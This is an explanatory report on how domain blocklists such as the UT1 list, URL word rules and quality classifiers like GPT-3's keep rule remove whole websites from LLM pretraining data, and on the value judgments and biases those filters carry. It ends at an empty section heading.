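# Domain blocklists in AI training data and the value judgments they contain

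## How whole websites are removed from training data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the ones before it. Later, in finetuning, developers train the model on a smaller, selected dataset to shape how it answers. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, and a large share of them come from the web.

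Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered snapshots of the web since 2007, and discard most of it during cleaning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the developers started with 252.6 billion pages for one corpus and trained on about 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty.

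Developers removed most of the missing pages individually, because of something in the text or because another copy existed, but they removed some because of their web address. A domain blocklist is a list of websites whose pages a developer removes regardless of what each page says. It is the bluntest of several ways a whole site can end up missing from training data.

"Website" can mean three different units. Take blog.example.org/flood, an invented page on the blog of a local history society. The whole address is the URL, which identifies one page. The hostname is blog.example.org. The domain is the registered name, example.org, and a rule that matches it also takes the society's forum and archive. Where thousands of unrelated writers share one blogging platform, a domain rule can take all of them. Lists often mix the units. The one in *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a corpus of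 permissively licensed text, has entries for whole domains such as python.org, for single university hostnames, and for one section of a site, the documentation pages of the company Hugging Face. (Machine-learning papers also use "domain" for a subject area such as mathematics, which is a separate sense of the word.)

### One page's path to the corpus

Pipelines for Common Crawl differ in their settings, but *FLUX* (2026), a report on one of the newer ones, calls their core design "largely homogeneous". The flood page would go through roughly these steps.

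URL filtering usually comes first because it takes little computation to check an address without opening the page. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) wanted their filtering to be neutral. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, they compared each address with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and also scored the words in the URL. If example.org is on such a list, this step removes the flood page and everything else the society has published without any person or program reading it.

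Text extraction comes next. A crawler saves a page as HTML code, and a parser has to separate the main text from menus, advertisements and footers. The choice of parser affects the model's performance. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained one model on text from an open-source parser and another on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, and the model trained on the parser's text scored clearly higher. The company Reflection wrote its own parser because open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If a parser cannot handle a site's content, the site reaches the later steps nearly empty, and a minimum-length rule then removes it.

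Language identification removes whole sites by design. A small classifier estimates the language of each page, and both RefinedWeb and FineWeb kept a page only if its score reached 0.65. RefinedWeb had 48% of its original pages left after this step, and language accounted for most of the loss. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus that keeps English and Chinese. All three corpora exclude sites written entirely in other languages, such as a history society's site in Welsh.

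Rule-based cleaning filters text by its length, symbols, repetition and line endings. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues dropped pages on which 12% or fewer of the lines end with punctuation, which removed about 10% of tokens. They rejected an older, stricter punctuation rule because it removed about 30%. Pages on the same site tend to be formatted alike, so a site made up of verse, tables or code can fail on nearly every page. Reflection applied the standard rules to the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam, and found that they would remove 80–88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all. Reflection had already judged these pages good, so the test measures a disagreement between two standards rather than an error rate.

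A quality classifier is a model that scores each page, either by its similarity to a reference corpus of text that the developer chose as good, or by a grading standard learned from another model. The developer then sets a threshold and removes the pages that score below it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the filter for Google's PaLM model, which used Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as examples of good text and Common Crawl as the contrast. Nobody makes a decision about example.org as a site, but if its volunteers all write in the same chatty style, a classifier will either keep most of its pages or remove most of them.

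Deduplication removes copies of pages, either before or after the pipeline scores them for quality. FineWeb kept one copy at random from each group of near-identical pages, while *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy. If a larger site has copied the flood page, the pipeline may remove the society's original. Deduplication can remove almost all of a site that mostly republishes other sites' text, although that text survives elsewhere. It can also make the training data worse. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 snapshots against one another, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. They then trained one model on the kept part of a 2013 snapshot and another on the removed part, and the model trained on the removed part was better. The kept part contained more advertisements and keyword lists.

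Mixing determines how often a model is trained on each kind of text. For *Olmo 3*, the developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, discarded the lowest 40% within each topic, and repeated the best text up to seven times. To weight the topics, they trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict benchmark scores from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. *Olmix* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that its best mixture needed about 20,000 training steps to match what unweighted data reached in 61,000. But the gain is measured on benchmarks, and the Olmo developers prioritized tasks in science, medicine, mathematics and code, so the method gives little reason to keep a high weight on topics that few benchmark questions cover.

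In this pipeline's page counts, filtering by address accounts for only a small part of the total. The last two rows are calculated from the counts before and after each step.

| Step in *Olmo 3* | Pages removed (billions) | Share of starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| URL filters | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Length rules | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition within a page | 32.1 | 12.5% |
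| Removal of boilerplate lines | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| English filter | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Sentence-level rules | 9.3 | 3.7% |
| Deduplication | 29.0 | about 11% |
| Quality cut and mixing | 6.5 | about 3% |

A step's removal rate depends on which steps ran before it. The English filter seems to remove very little here, but when Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied an English filter on its own to a random sample of Common Crawl, only 28.2% of the tokens remained. The Olmo developers ran theirs late because it was slow, and by then rules about length, symbols and repetition must already have removed most pages in other languages. The records would show a Hungarian site as removed for being too short or too repetitive, rather than as non-English. The URL filters' 0.9% is also an average over the whole corpus, and a site on a blocklist loses all of its pages.

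### Five routes to exclusion

An explicit blocklist is easier to audit than the other ways of removing a website, because anyone who has the list can check whether a site is on it.

An allowlist names the only sources that a developer may use, so a site is excluded unless someone approves it. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, the makers checked by hand the 1,000 domains with the most Creative Commons text and kept the 537 whose licences they could confirm. For *MixtureVitae*, two authors, one with a legal background, examined terms of use and chose about 50 domains. An allowlist leaves no record of most of the sites it excludes, because nobody considered them.

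A classifier that scores nearly all of a site's pages low has the same effect as putting the site on a blocklist, but no list records the exclusion. The only way to discover it is to run the classifier on the site's pages and count how many score low.

Site owners can also keep their sites out of training data with a crawler opt-out, an instruction to AI crawlers that is usually in a file called robots.txt. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose makers applied current opt-outs retroactively to every crawl since 2013. However, the site owner may not have written the instruction. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) identifies shop and hosting platforms that write it by default.

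A site with a very small weight in the training mixture stays in the corpus and would appear on a published list of included sites, but the model seldom or never trains on it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model trains on code 2.3 times on average and on non-English web text 0.71 times, so at least 29% of the non-English web tokens that survived every filter were never used in pretraining.

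### What filters are for, and why they need a standard

Some reasons for excluding websites are hardly controversial. Developers block malicious domains and pornography, and they remove spam because machine-made lists of keywords are poor examples of language. They also use only licensed sources to reduce legal risk.

Developers also filter data to make training more efficient, but whether this helps depends on how much computing power they have. Mohri and colleagues took random samples of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of a sample of 670 million tokens, and trained models of several sizes on each. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was limited, but the best when models were large enough and trained for long enough. Under those conditions, even documents with their words shuffled into random order helped. They conclude that with enough compute "the best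 data filter is no data filter", and estimate that this could hold for a full pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation, Beam's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24, some 300,000 times less, so efficiency remains a sound reason to filter today. The study measured only how well models predict text from three datasets that are themselves filtered or synthetic. It did not test what a model would repeat from a fraudulent site, and its result has no bearing on licences.

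Whatever the purpose, a filter has to rank pages or sort them into acceptable and unacceptable, and that takes a standard. The mathematics in the *Beam Model Technical Report* makes this plain. Reflection defines the efficiency of a filter F as

e(F) = (q_kept − q_all) / r

where q_all is the average quality score of the whole pool, q_kept is the average score of what remains, and r is the share of tokens removed. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Any filter that does better does so relative to q, and q came from a language model that graded sample pages from 0 to 4 under a handwritten prompt. Change the prompt and a different filter may come out ahead.

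Standards for "quality" differ. Reflection tested two widely used public classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, on pages that its staff had labelled good or bad. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 and 0.52 respectively. That test set was small and deliberately difficult. On an ordinary sample of web pages, labelled by Reflection's own model, the scores were 0.60 and 0.66. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was designed to find teaching material, so its weak agreement with another company's idea of a good page is unsurprising. Whether a site stays in the training data can therefore depend on which classifier a developer uses.

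### When a value judgment is hidden

A standard is a problem only when nobody can see it or argue with it. In this report, a hidden value judgment is a choice about what deserves to be learned that is built into a category, threshold or reference corpus, and that its makers have not stated or defended as such. To test for one, an auditor finds the setting, shows that another reasonable setting would keep different sites, and searches the documentation for a reason based on the worth of the material. If there is such a reason, the judgment is not hidden, even if people dislike it.

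FineWeb-Edu is fairly open about its value judgments. Penedo and colleagues had a language model grade 460,000 pages for educational value. They explained that they told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. They published the prompt and defended the cut-off of 3 out of 5 with benchmark results. They also measured the side effects, which included more text on education and history and less on business, entertainment and travel. *TBDFiltering* (2026) is similarly open about its grading prompt, so critics can dispute its weights of 40% for language, 40% for knowledge and 20% for safety and reliability.

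Value judgments are harder to see when a blocklist sorts sites into categories. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for mobile phones, describes URL filtering with the UT1 list, a categorised blocklist that Université Toulouse Capitole keeps for school and university networks. It groups adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news together as undesirable or harmful content. A technician can establish that a site distributes malware, but classifying an outlet as fake news requires a view of what reliable reporting is. A developer who adopts the whole list adopts that view along with the malware protection. Filters trained on reference corpora can also carry judgments that nobody intended. Those trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered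 Large Language Models* (2026).

Disputes about exclusions often confuse what a developer removed, why, and whether the removal changed the model. Each question needs different evidence. Lists, scores and page counts show what was removed but are a poor guide to motive. For example, RefinedWeb's URL filter removed Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv from the web portion because Penedo and colleagues expected users to add those sources from curated collections. A reader who had only the list might wrongly conclude that they thought little of encyclopedias and science.

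An ablation tests whether filtering changed a model by training otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient. For FineWeb, each comparison used models of 1.71 billion parameters, trained twice on different random samples to reduce the effect of chance. In these tests, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%. This is good evidence that a filter that cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion improved performance on academic questions. It does not show how removing a single newspaper or forum would affect a model, or how a filtered model would discuss religion or local politics, because the benchmarks did not cover these questions.

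## Choosing and cleaning a ready-made blocklist

Developers usually take a domain blocklist that somebody else maintains, choose which of its categories to use, and decide how an entry should match a page. A careful developer then runs the list on a sample of the crawl, inspects the largest matches by hand, corrects the list, and records the result. Any of these steps can remove sites by mistake.

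### Picking the list

Several open pipelines start from the UT1 list, which Fabrice Prigent maintains at Université Toulouse Capitole. It was originally used to control web browsing on campus. Bonnetain's minutes, *Réunion du 28 novembre 2005* (2005), record a talk Prigent gave about the system to a French computer security group. The slides from the talk, OSSIR's *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet* (2005), give four reasons why a university of 20,000 people filtered the web: undesirable sites took up 30% of its bandwidth, some content was illegal, some was a security risk, and some wasted working time. The slides put newspapers in the last group, with games and casinos.

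The university applied only part of its own list. Prigent had twelve blocklists and one allowlist, but the default connection blocked only pornography, spyware and pirated software. Staff could switch to a connection that blocked only spyware, while libraries and some computer rooms had tighter rules. Prigent told the audience to decide what rate of false positives they could accept. He warned that a school, a household or a company would get different results from the same method, but he did not discuss training corpora.

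People and programs both add entries. In the list's readme file, Prigent credits a web robot, outside databases, his own additions and more than a dozen named volunteers. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji et al., 2022) reports that Prigent updates the list two or three times a week, and that the robots search known indexes and explore outward from addresses already on the list. The adult category had about 2 million domains in January 2020 and 4.5 million entries in the copy that developers used for RefinedWeb in 2023. That is a net gain of roughly 2,000 a day, far more than one maintainer could read, so probably no one has ever looked at most of these sites.

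The list nevertheless has a good reputation. France's education ministry called it a national reference in a written answer that the Assemblée nationale published between 2007 and 2012. In a later answer, the ministry ranked it among the best available and said that many organisations outside the school system relied on it. German school networks can install it with a script, IT-Zukunft Schule's *e2guardian-update-blacklists* (2023). Pipelines from 2026 still use it, including those in *FLUX* and *From Data to Device*. But the ministry was recommending a tool for protecting pupils, and a list that does this well can still remove a lot of text that a language model could usefully learn from.

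### Picking the categories

Some of the lists in the UT1 collection are not meant for blocking. *UT1 Blacklists* (olbat, 2017), a GitHub mirror of the collection, had 65 categories in October 2024. Besides 4.6 million adult entries, it had 4,574 press sites, 2,332 sports sites, 1,485 blogs, 179 translation sites and 28 cooking sites. The "child" category lists 75 sites that children under ten may visit. Another category lists 2,904 educational sites for French libraries. A third is for students taking a particular French exam, with a warning not to use it for anything else. An undated category file from OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, has four category names that the mirror lacks, including "ai".

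If a developer loads the whole collection and rejects every match, the pipeline deletes newspapers, cookery sites and the libraries' recommended sources along with the pornography. The appendix to *FLUX* describes a rule like this, which removes every page from a domain listed in any category, but the main text describes the same step as a filter for domains associated with adult content. The two descriptions agree only if the makers loaded only adult categories, and the appendix does not list the categories they loaded.

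Penedo and colleagues selected ten categories for RefinedWeb and published their sizes. The last column below gives the sizes in olbat's mirror in October 2024.

| UT1 category | Contents | Entries used for RefinedWeb | Entries in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Erotic to pornographic sites | 4,516,478 | 4,642,992 |
| phishing | Phishing and malware | 42,445 | 135,598 |
| dating | Dating sites | 3,829 | 4,262 |
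| gambling | Online casinos | 1,365 | 5,661 |
| filehosting | Hosts of files, videos and pictures | 909 | 939 |
| ddos | Sites related to denial-of-service attacks | 421 | 421 |
| agressif | Hate, racism and similar | 390 | 394 |
| chat | Online chat | 244 | 264 |
| mixed_adult | Sites with some adult content | 153 | 157 |
| arjel | Gambling sites regulated in France | 69 | 69 |

Adult sites account for 98.9% of the 4.57 million entries. Their share of the pages removed could be lower, because one large file host or chat service can have more pages than thousands of small pornographic sites.

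The columns also suggest which categories get regular attention. Phishing more than tripled and gambling quadrupled, while the hate category grew by four entries. These are net changes, so they may hide some additions and removals, but a category with fewer than 400 entries is nowhere near a complete list of racist websites. Whether a racist site stayed in RefinedWeb must have depended largely on whether a contributor to a French university's list had come across it. Prigent's readme describes the category only as "aggressive sites (xenophobe, ..)", so a developer can't tell from it whether the category would include, for example, a nationalist party's newspaper.

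### Choosing the matching unit

UT1 has separate files for domains and URLs. Abadji and colleagues explain that this lets it block all of a site devoted to adult content, but only parts of a site where users post many kinds of material. A pipeline can easily lose this distinction.

Suppose thousands of people write on a platform called blogs.example. Alice publishes erotic fiction there, so the blocklist includes alice.blogs.example. Bob writes about gardening. A program that compares hostnames removes Alice's pages and keeps Bob's. A program that shortens each page's address to its registered domain looks up blogs.example, finds no entry for it, and keeps both. If the developer also shortens the entries on the list, the program removes every blog on the platform, including Bob's.

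The reverse problem arises when the list has an entry for blogs.example itself. Exact hostname matching misses both blogs because neither address is identical to the entry, while a rule that also checks parent domains removes the whole platform.

*FLUX* looks up each page's registered domain and requires an exact match. Unless its makers also shortened the list's entries to registered domains, the filter would ignore entries for single blogs and remove a platform only when the platform itself is listed. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) blocks by hostname. This works for platforms that give each writer a separate hostname, but not for those where writers share one and only the rest of the address differs.

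### Running the list on a sample and inspecting the largest matches

Penedo and colleagues tested their ten categories on a sample of 832 million pages before they used the list on the full crawl. The list matched 6.04 million pages, or 0.73%. The number of matches per entry ranged from one to 79,000. They then inspected by hand every entry with more than 4,000 matches and took popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites off the list. These domains made up fewer than 100 of the more than 4.5 million entries, but they accounted for a significant portion of the pages that the list would have removed.

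A few wrongly listed domains can cause a blocklist to remove many pages by mistake. Suppose a blocklist matches 10,000 domains in a crawl and 50 of them do not belong on it, an error rate of 0.5% by domain. If those 50 are large platforms with 20,000 pages each and the other 9,950 have 100 pages each, the list removes 1,000,000 pages by mistake and 995,000 correctly, so about half of the removed pages are errors.

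In general, if w is the share of matched domains that are wrong, a is the average number of pages on a wrong domain and b is the average on a correct one, the share of removed pages that are errors is

E = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

In the example, w is 0.005 and a is 200 times b, which gives 50.1%. The ratio of a to b matters as much as w does, and a developer can find that ratio only by testing on real pages, not from the list itself.

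The sampling method also matters. An auditor in this example who drew 200 of the matched domains at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no errors, whereas about 100 of 200 randomly drawn removed pages would be errors. Penedo and colleagues' method of starting with the largest matches is even quicker, since correcting 50 entries recovers a million pages.

But this method overlooks small sites. Suppose that 500 of the 9,950 small domains in the example were also listed by mistake. They hold 50,000 pages, about 2.5% of everything removed, and an inspector who starts from the top would never reach them. Removing them hardly changes the corpus, but for site owners it is a much bigger mistake than the first one, because it affects ten times as many of them. In RefinedWeb's test, at most 1,510 entries can have had more than 4,000 matches (6.04 million ÷ 4,000), and nobody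 inspected the rest. A random sample of 100 domains from below the cut-off would have taken about a day to check, and if 5% of the small sites were listed by mistake, it would have turned up about five of them.

### What the list gets wrong

Abadji and colleagues used the UT1 blocklist's adult category to label pages in OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus made from a crawl in late 2021, and let the corpus's users decide whether to delete them. They labelled 32,870 of about 52 million French documents. They read the first 100 labelled documents and judged 77 to be sexually explicit. Two of the other 23 came from LGBTQI+ websites.

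The list marked 1,063 pages from tetu.com, the site of the French LGBTQ magazine Têtu, as adult. That one entry accounted for 3.2% of all the French pages it marked. A site of that size could easily fall below a cut-off of 4,000 matches.

These figures are limited because the first 100 documents in a file are not a random sample, and several may come from the same site. The audit also did not include a check of each Têtu page. Still, an error rate near 23% of pages would be high for a tool that deletes text without anyone reading it. The audit was possible because OSCAR had labelled the pages and kept them. Once a pipeline has deleted them, anyone repeating the check has to go back to the original crawl.

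School and home filters have long had similar trouble. Edelman's *Blocked Site Archives* collects sites that commercial filters blocked in 2001. One filter, Cyber Patrol, classed a supplier of home health care equipment as "Adult/Sexually Explicit" on three dates between August and October, so the mistake lasted at least six weeks. UT1 has a category for sex education sites, which olbat's table describes as sites that filters can mistake for pornography. That category has 20 entries, compared with 4.6 million in the adult category, and RefinedWeb's published procedure does not mention using it as a list of exceptions.

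Sometimes a filter blocks a page because of how a category is defined, rather than by mistake. Kaspersky's *Information about website categories* puts pages about sex education and sexuality in human relationships under adult content, so a filter that blocks a page on contraception is working as intended. A parent may reasonably want that for a young child, but a developer who uses the category to filter a training corpus makes the same choice for every adult who will use the model.

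The evidence on health and LGBT sites is mostly individual cases and one small sample. It shows that such errors occur on lists that schools use and developers reuse, but not how often they affect these sites as a group. An auditor could estimate the rate by taking a few hundred such sites from an independent directory and checking each one against the blocklist.

UT1 also misses sites. It detected a smaller proportion of adult content in Abadji and colleagues' version of OSCAR than earlier research had found in a previous version, and they took this as a sign that the blocklist performed poorly. Okazaki and colleagues thought UT1 might cover too few Japanese pages and added rules that blocked a hostname if more than 0.1% of its pages contained the name of a dating site, or more than 0.5% contained an expression from their own list of harmful terms.

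Those thresholds are very low. On a hypothetical news site with 10,000 pages, eleven articles that name a dating app would be enough to remove the other 9,989. The authors wrote that they put recall before precision, meaning that they preferred to catch as many harmful sites as possible even if they also caught harmless ones, and that "a lot of non-harmful websites" ended up on the list as a result. They did this to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. They were open about this trade-off, but they did not publish an estimate of how many harmless sites were on the list, which readers would need to judge whether it was worth making.

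### Word rules for addresses

A blocklist catches only the sites its contributors know about. Penedo and colleagues therefore added three rules that look for words in the URL, each with its own word list.

The strict rule searches for unmistakable terms anywhere in the address, even if punctuation splits them up, since some site owners break words apart to get past filters. Its list leaves out short, ambiguous strings, because a search for "ass" would also match "massachusetts". The hard rule matches words such as "porn" only when they stand alone between separators. The soft rule removes a page only if its address has at least two words from a list that includes "sex", "webcam" and "escort". The two-word minimum is meant to protect medical and legal pages, where a single such word is common.

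The rules are sensible and probably spare many pages that a cruder search would remove, but they don't distinguish pages about sexual content or services from pages that offer them. For example, the hard rule would remove a news article at the invented address example.org/news/revenge-porn-law. A health charity's page at example.org/sex-work/escort-safety, also invented, would be removed because its address contains two soft words. In both cases the site's other pages would remain, unless the flagged words were part of the hostname.

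### How neutral was "neutral filtering"?

Penedo and colleagues list "neutral filtering" among RefinedWeb's design principles. They had read research showing that text-based classifiers remove too much writing by minorities, and that the word list used to filter an older corpus, C4, removed legal and medical pages. They decided to filter adult content by web address alone and to use machine learning only to identify languages.

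As a description of the method, this is mostly fair. No model read a page and rejected it for being indecent. But a model did have some influence on the word rules, because the authors chose the words by hand, guided by pages that ToxicBERT, a classifier for toxic language, had scored as extreme. If ToxicBERT tends to overrate the toxicity of certain kinds of writing, some of that tendency could have reached the word lists, although a person reviewed them.

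The word "neutral" fits the choice of categories less well. The design principle mentions URL filtering only for adult content, but the ten categories also cover dating, gambling, chat, file hosting and hate. The appendix gives a broader reason, which is to remove domains that are adult, that may harm users, or that consist mostly of spam and unstructured text. That is a good reason to remove phishing sites and file hosts but a weaker one to remove dating sites, and it does not explain why RefinedWeb removed gambling sites but not drug sites, for which UT1 also had a category. Another developer with the same three aims could reasonably choose differently. RefinedWeb lists the categories and their sizes, which is more than many developers publish, but it does not justify each category.

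Judging pages by their address also carries over any bias already in the list, as Têtu's entry shows. Penedo and colleagues avoided classifiers to protect minorities, but Abadji and colleagues turned to them for the same purpose. After finding LGBTQI+ sites on the blocklist, they recommended models that read the text as the next step, and Okazaki and colleagues report that the next OSCAR release used a language model for its adult filter. The first two groups each had evidence of a real fault in the method they rejected. To settle the matter, someone would have to run both methods on the same hand-checked pages and count the errors separately for LGBT, medical and other sites.

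Penedo and colleagues' separate blocklist of curated sources included Wikipedia, arXiv, Reddit, GitHub, Stack Overflow, Hacker News and the US patent office. Blocking these sources avoided duplicates and strengthened their experiment. They wanted to show that ordinary web pages were enough to train a good model, and a critic could otherwise have credited the result to Wikipedia.

Blocking whole domains had side effects here as well. RefinedWeb blocked all of statmt.org to exclude one collection of European Parliament text. Training on RefinedWeb alone also leaves out Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles from their original sites.

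For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues reused part of this setup, including a URL blocklist for adult content. A model trained on the filtered pages scored better than one trained on unfiltered pages. But the filtering also included a language filter and rules on quality and repetition, so the comparison doesn't show whether the blocklist contributed to the gain.

### Stale entries and missing complaints

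Most of the errors in OSCAR's sample were sites that did not belong on the list. Abadji and colleagues suppose these addresses once hosted adult sites and later changed owners. Anyone can buy a domain when its registration lapses, so a bakery may end up with an address that a robot added to the adult list ten years earlier. UT1 has a category for reassigned websites, but it held only eight entries in October 2024.

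Crawls make this harder, because a corpus may combine snapshots from many years, while the list reflects a single date. A current list that still includes the bakery's domain can wrongly remove its pages from a recent snapshot. Once the maintainer corrects the entry, the list lets through the old pornography in a 2013 snapshot. A developer can reduce both errors by filtering each snapshot with a version of the list from about the same time. Olbat's mirror, which has copied the list daily since 2017, may make this possible for snapshots taken since then.

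On a campus network, users find many of the mistakes when they try to open a page, see a notice that the filter has blocked it, and complain. OSSIR's slides report one complaint and ten requests for the allowlist in a typical week in Toulouse. Prigent admits in the readme that "mistakes may exist" and gives an e-mail address for corrections. In its answer to the Assemblée nationale, the ministry mentions an online form for adding or removing addresses and insists that school filtering must not discriminate.

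None of this works for training data. No reader sees a blocking notice, and developers do not tell owners that the pipeline has dropped their sites. An owner who learned of the listing could ask Toulouse to remove it, and might succeed, but the removal would not reach the copies that developers had already made. Programmers have to update the copy in the software library *ut1_blocklist* (docs.rs) by hand, for example. The removal also would not change a finished corpus or a model already trained on it.

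### Recording the result

Okazaki and colleagues report that hostname filtering cut the Japanese corpus from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million, a loss of 6.7%. The loss in characters was 11.5%, so the removed pages were on average considerably longer than the ones that stayed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the filter destroyed a lot of substantial writing, because the same step also removed Wikipedia, which they planned to add back from another source, and 5ch, a large Japanese discussion forum. Since they report one total for all five criteria instead of separate counts, nobody can work out how much of the loss came from UT1, from the dating-site rule or from Wikipedia.

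*FLUX* gives a more detailed record, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports that the UT1 filter removed 12,057 documents containing 16.8 million tokens, or 0.26% of all tokens. The same table lists the input as 424.9 billion tokens, which would make the share only 0.004%. If the count covers the whole input, the filter removed about one document in 20,000, whereas RefinedWeb's selection from the same list matched about one in 138. The percentages for the other URL steps imply a total of roughly 6.4 billion tokens, so the makers may have counted these steps on a small part of the data. In that case, the filter removed around 0.3% of documents, which is much closer to RefinedWeb's rate. Both rates seem too low for a filter that rejects newspapers, shops and blogs, which suggests that the makers loaded only some of the categories after all.

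*FLUX* also uses RefinedWeb's names for the URL word rules but swaps two of them, so comparing the pipelines by rule name would match opposite settings. In *FLUX*, the "strict" rule matches a word only between separators, and the "hard" rule matches the string anywhere in the URL. The hard rule removed 2,545 documents, and the strict rule removed 343.

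## How quality classifiers sort whole websites

Even without a list of domains, a quality classifier can remove nearly all of a website whose pages share a style or subject. How much of the site remains depends on the standard used to score pages and the rule for keeping them.

### The GPT-3 keep rule

OpenAI published the exact rule it used to filter training data for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so anyone can work out what the filter does to a site. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a filter based on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weights the words on a page and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The developers trained it with Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) as positive examples, and unfiltered pages from Common Crawl as negative examples.

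There was no fixed cut-off. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. The setting α, which controls how rare large values are, was 9. In NumPy, the software library that the rule refers to, draws start at zero, and the probability that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α. For a page with score s, x is 1 − s, so

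P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

The table applies this to an invented site of 200 pages that all have the same score.

| Score of every page | Chance of keeping a page | Average number of pages kept | Chance that the whole site disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 85 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 54% |

Brown and colleagues used random draws so that the corpus would still include some pages unlike the reference text. This works over the whole web but makes little difference for a small site with low scores, since more than half of such sites disappear and most of the others keep a single page. They then trained GPT-3 on only 40% of the filtered Common Crawl pages. If that portion was random, the chance that training included no pages from the low-scoring site rises to 78%.

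The value judgments in this rule lie in the choice of reference corpus and α. Brown and colleagues set α to match the scores their classifier gave WebText, and they report that the filter improved the model's predictions on other kinds of text. For *The Pile*, an open corpus with a similar filter, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) chose α = 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed. Their filter kept 24% of Common Crawl at that setting and would have kept 6% at α = 9. The site that scores 0.1 throughout would keep about 29 of its 200 pages at α = 3 and fewer than one at α = 9. Neither reason for choosing α concerns the sites that lose pages.

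### Whose writing scored low

The GPT-3 filter's reference corpus came close to being a list of domains, although the filter had no actual list. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the 311,000 domains in OpenWebText, the open copy of WebText, supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the two largest sources. So apart from Wikipedia and the books, the classifier's examples of good text came mostly from about 3,100 websites.

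Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description. They trained it on 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the book collection Books3 as curated text, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as ordinary web text. It distinguished the two with 91.7% accuracy. They then scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of publication and can be linked to census data by ZIP code.

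An article's subject made a large difference to its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

The researchers also compared average scores for 968 schools, using a regression to separate factors that tend to occur together. Newspapers scored higher in places that were more urban and had more college graduates and more expensive homes. Larger schools and public schools also scored higher. Each effect was modest. A school in an entirely urban county scored 6.9 points above an otherwise similar school in an entirely rural county, and a doubling of local home values added 1 point.

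These effects can add up, though. In a hypothetical example, one school is in a wholly urban county, and 60% of nearby adults have degrees. Another is in a wholly rural county where 20% do, homes are worth a quarter as much, and the school has a quarter as many students. The regression predicts that the urban school will score about 12.5 points higher. If their articles scored 0.35 and 0.225, the GPT-3 rule would keep 1.1% of the urban school's articles and 0.6% of the rural school's. An urban school article would be about twice as likely to enter the corpus, but both schools would lose about 99% of their articles.

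This is good evidence that the filter favoured some communities' writing, but location and the other factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample covered only schools that used one company's website template, so it was not random. The regression did not control for subject matter, so part of the gap may come from what rural students write about rather than how they write.

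Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores agreed poorly with three other standards of good writing. They made the comparison because prosperous schools might simply produce better newspapers, which would justify the filter's higher scores for them.

Researchers used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). The test would have detected even a small difference, because with this many articles, that p-value implies that the two score distributions differed by at most about two percentage points at any score. The filter would therefore have given almost no protection to a developer who relied on it to exclude unreliable news.

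Essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, gave a similar result. The filter's scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate products' quality scored 67 points above those on the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and nonfiction, and lower than fan fiction. Some of the prize winners came from Books3, a collection that had supplied positive examples for training the filter.

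Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model, so their study cannot show that GPT-3 served rural or poorer users worse. They cite *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, in which Gao (2021) trained models on equal amounts of text filtered at different values of α and found that aggressive filtering hurt the models' performance on tasks. This result does not show how well the models serve any particular group.

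### Where newer filters put the judgment

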